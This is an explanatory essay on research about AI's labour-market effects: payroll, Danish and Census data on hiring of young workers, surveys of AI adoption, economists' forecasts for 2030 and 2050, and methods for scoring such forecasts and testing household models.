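The most detailed evidence on young workers is still *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It first reported a 13 per cent employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and their less exposed peers. The gap was 16 per cent in the November 2025 version, with data to September 2025, and 19 per cent in the August 2026 revision, with data to June 2026. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is still no sign of widespread displacement across the economy.

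The economists call these figures descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official American household survey for June to August 2026. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

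Danish data link the fall in hiring to particular employers. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matches an official survey of technology use to monthly wage records and measures how far each firm's employment later departed from its 2021–2022 trend. Compared with similar firms that did not use AI, employment at firms that first used it in 2023 was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 per cent below trend. At firms using AI, employment was 25 per cent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in other occupations, while pay did not change.

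Firms that choose to use AI may differ in other ways, and Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. They attribute only about a quarter of the fall in employment in exposed industries to AI use. An earlier Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers but no strong link to whether their employer used AI. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but that firms that use AI intensively do not employ noticeably fewer people than others.

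Most employers also report that AI has had no effect on their total headcount. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. Of these, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it and 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

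This evidence can already correct some assumptions in household simulations. The Irish study assumes that existing workers of any age lose jobs and that pay rises by 2.6 per cent, while the payroll and Danish records suggest that employers have mostly hired fewer young people and left pay unchanged. A modeller simulating the late 2020s could start by reducing the number of young people who enter exposed jobs, which is more natural in a dynamic model than in a static one.

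The effect so far is much smaller than a 7 per cent loss of jobs. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would normally make up 2 per cent of all workers (an invented share), a 19 per cent gap amounts to about 0.4 per cent of all jobs.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI use differ widely because the surveys count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The table adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), calculated from the Census Bureau survey and weighted by number of employees.

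| Survey | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau business survey | The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of the workforce at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |

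None of these figures is the share of work that people do with AI, which is needed for the Anthropic scenarios. That share must be much lower than 78 per cent. In the last survey, 35 per cent of executives used AI for up to an hour a week, and in the population survey, only 12 per cent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Census Bureau data. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more parts of the business were more likely to report a fall in employment. If that pattern holds as firms extend their use, estimates from 2023 to 2026 will be too low for later years. But even a perfect estimate for 2023 to 2026 would not show how soon people would find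 work if a fifth of the workforce were looking, or who would own the profits.

### Forecasts that someone can score

For 2030 and beyond, a modeller can use forecasts by people who study the subject. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

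Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. Economists put 39 per cent on slow progress, 47 per cent on moderate progress and 14 per cent on rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. They then forecast the American economy, both overall and on the assumption of each scenario. The table gives the median economist's answers:

| | Latest | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
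|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

With slow progress, 59.2 per cent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. Rapid progress would make the labour force about 7 per cent smaller than slow progress would, the same proportion as the job losses in the Irish study. That study's "upper bound" is therefore close to what the median economist expects by 2050 in a scenario that economists consider unlikely. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges, they found about a 14 per cent chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid. With a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, the chance of both is roughly 2 per cent.

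Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about whether it would arrive. Comparing economic models is therefore more useful than waiting for agreement about the technology. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 121 took part, and they answered before most of the AI progress of 2026.

Anyone can score such forecasts later. For a range that a forecaster expects to contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time, a standard score is:

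*score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it*

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts that between 60 and 62 per cent of adults will be in the labour force in 2030, and another predicts between 55 and 64. If the outcome is 61, the first scores 2 and the second scores 9. If it is 58, the first scores 22 and the second still scores 9. The rule favours narrow ranges but heavily penalises those that miss the outcome.

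Forecasts about rapid progress are harder to score because nobody can check them unless it happens, and the economists estimate only about a one-in-seven chance that it will by 2030. Yet those are the forecasts a ministry would need for a very large shock.

A forecast also has to name a statistic that someone will publish. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Neither group can check its forecast just by looking at total employment, which also depends on interest rates, demand and much else. A household modeller could instead publish a range for the number of people receiving a particular unemployment benefit at the end of 2028, and deposit it in a public archive that records the date.

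The statistic can change between making a forecast and checking it. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. It then asked about any business function, and about 18 per cent said yes. A forecast of 15 per cent for the end of the year would have been too high for the first question and too low for the second. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence". A forecaster therefore needs to record the exact question and say what should happen if it changes.

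### From small shocks to large ones

A sceptic could accept every test so far and still object that good scores on small shocks prove little about very large ones. For example, the two elasticity formulas for labour supply give nearly the same result for a modest rise in the participation tax rate, so few data sets could distinguish them. But they give completely different results when work brings no financial gain.

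Scoring also cannot quickly show who is better at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives mass displacement by 2035 a 2 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent. If it does not happen, the first will have given the actual outcome a 98 per cent chance and the second 90 per cent, which is hardly any reason to prefer the first. Superforecasters have a better record than most people, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions over much shorter periods.

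An outsider can still check the tax and benefit calculation, because it has a correct answer for any household under a given law, however many households are in the same position. The check works even for a displaced lawyer with savings and a mortgage when the survey includes no such person. Tests against small shocks can also rule models out. If a model assigns most of the job losses of 2023 to 2026 to experienced workers, when employers mainly stopped hiring young ones, there is little reason to trust its forecast of who would lose work in a much larger shock.

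Modellers could also forecast in stages. Before unemployment rises, they would publish forecasts of benefit spending and tax revenue at unemployment rates of 6, 8, 10 and 15 per cent. If the revenue forecast then proved wrong by 1 per cent at the first level, 2 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, the ministry would know that the model was failing before it had to rely on the forecast for 15 per cent. The method works only if the shock arrives gradually, because a sudden jump to 15 per cent would leave no time to learn from the earlier stages.
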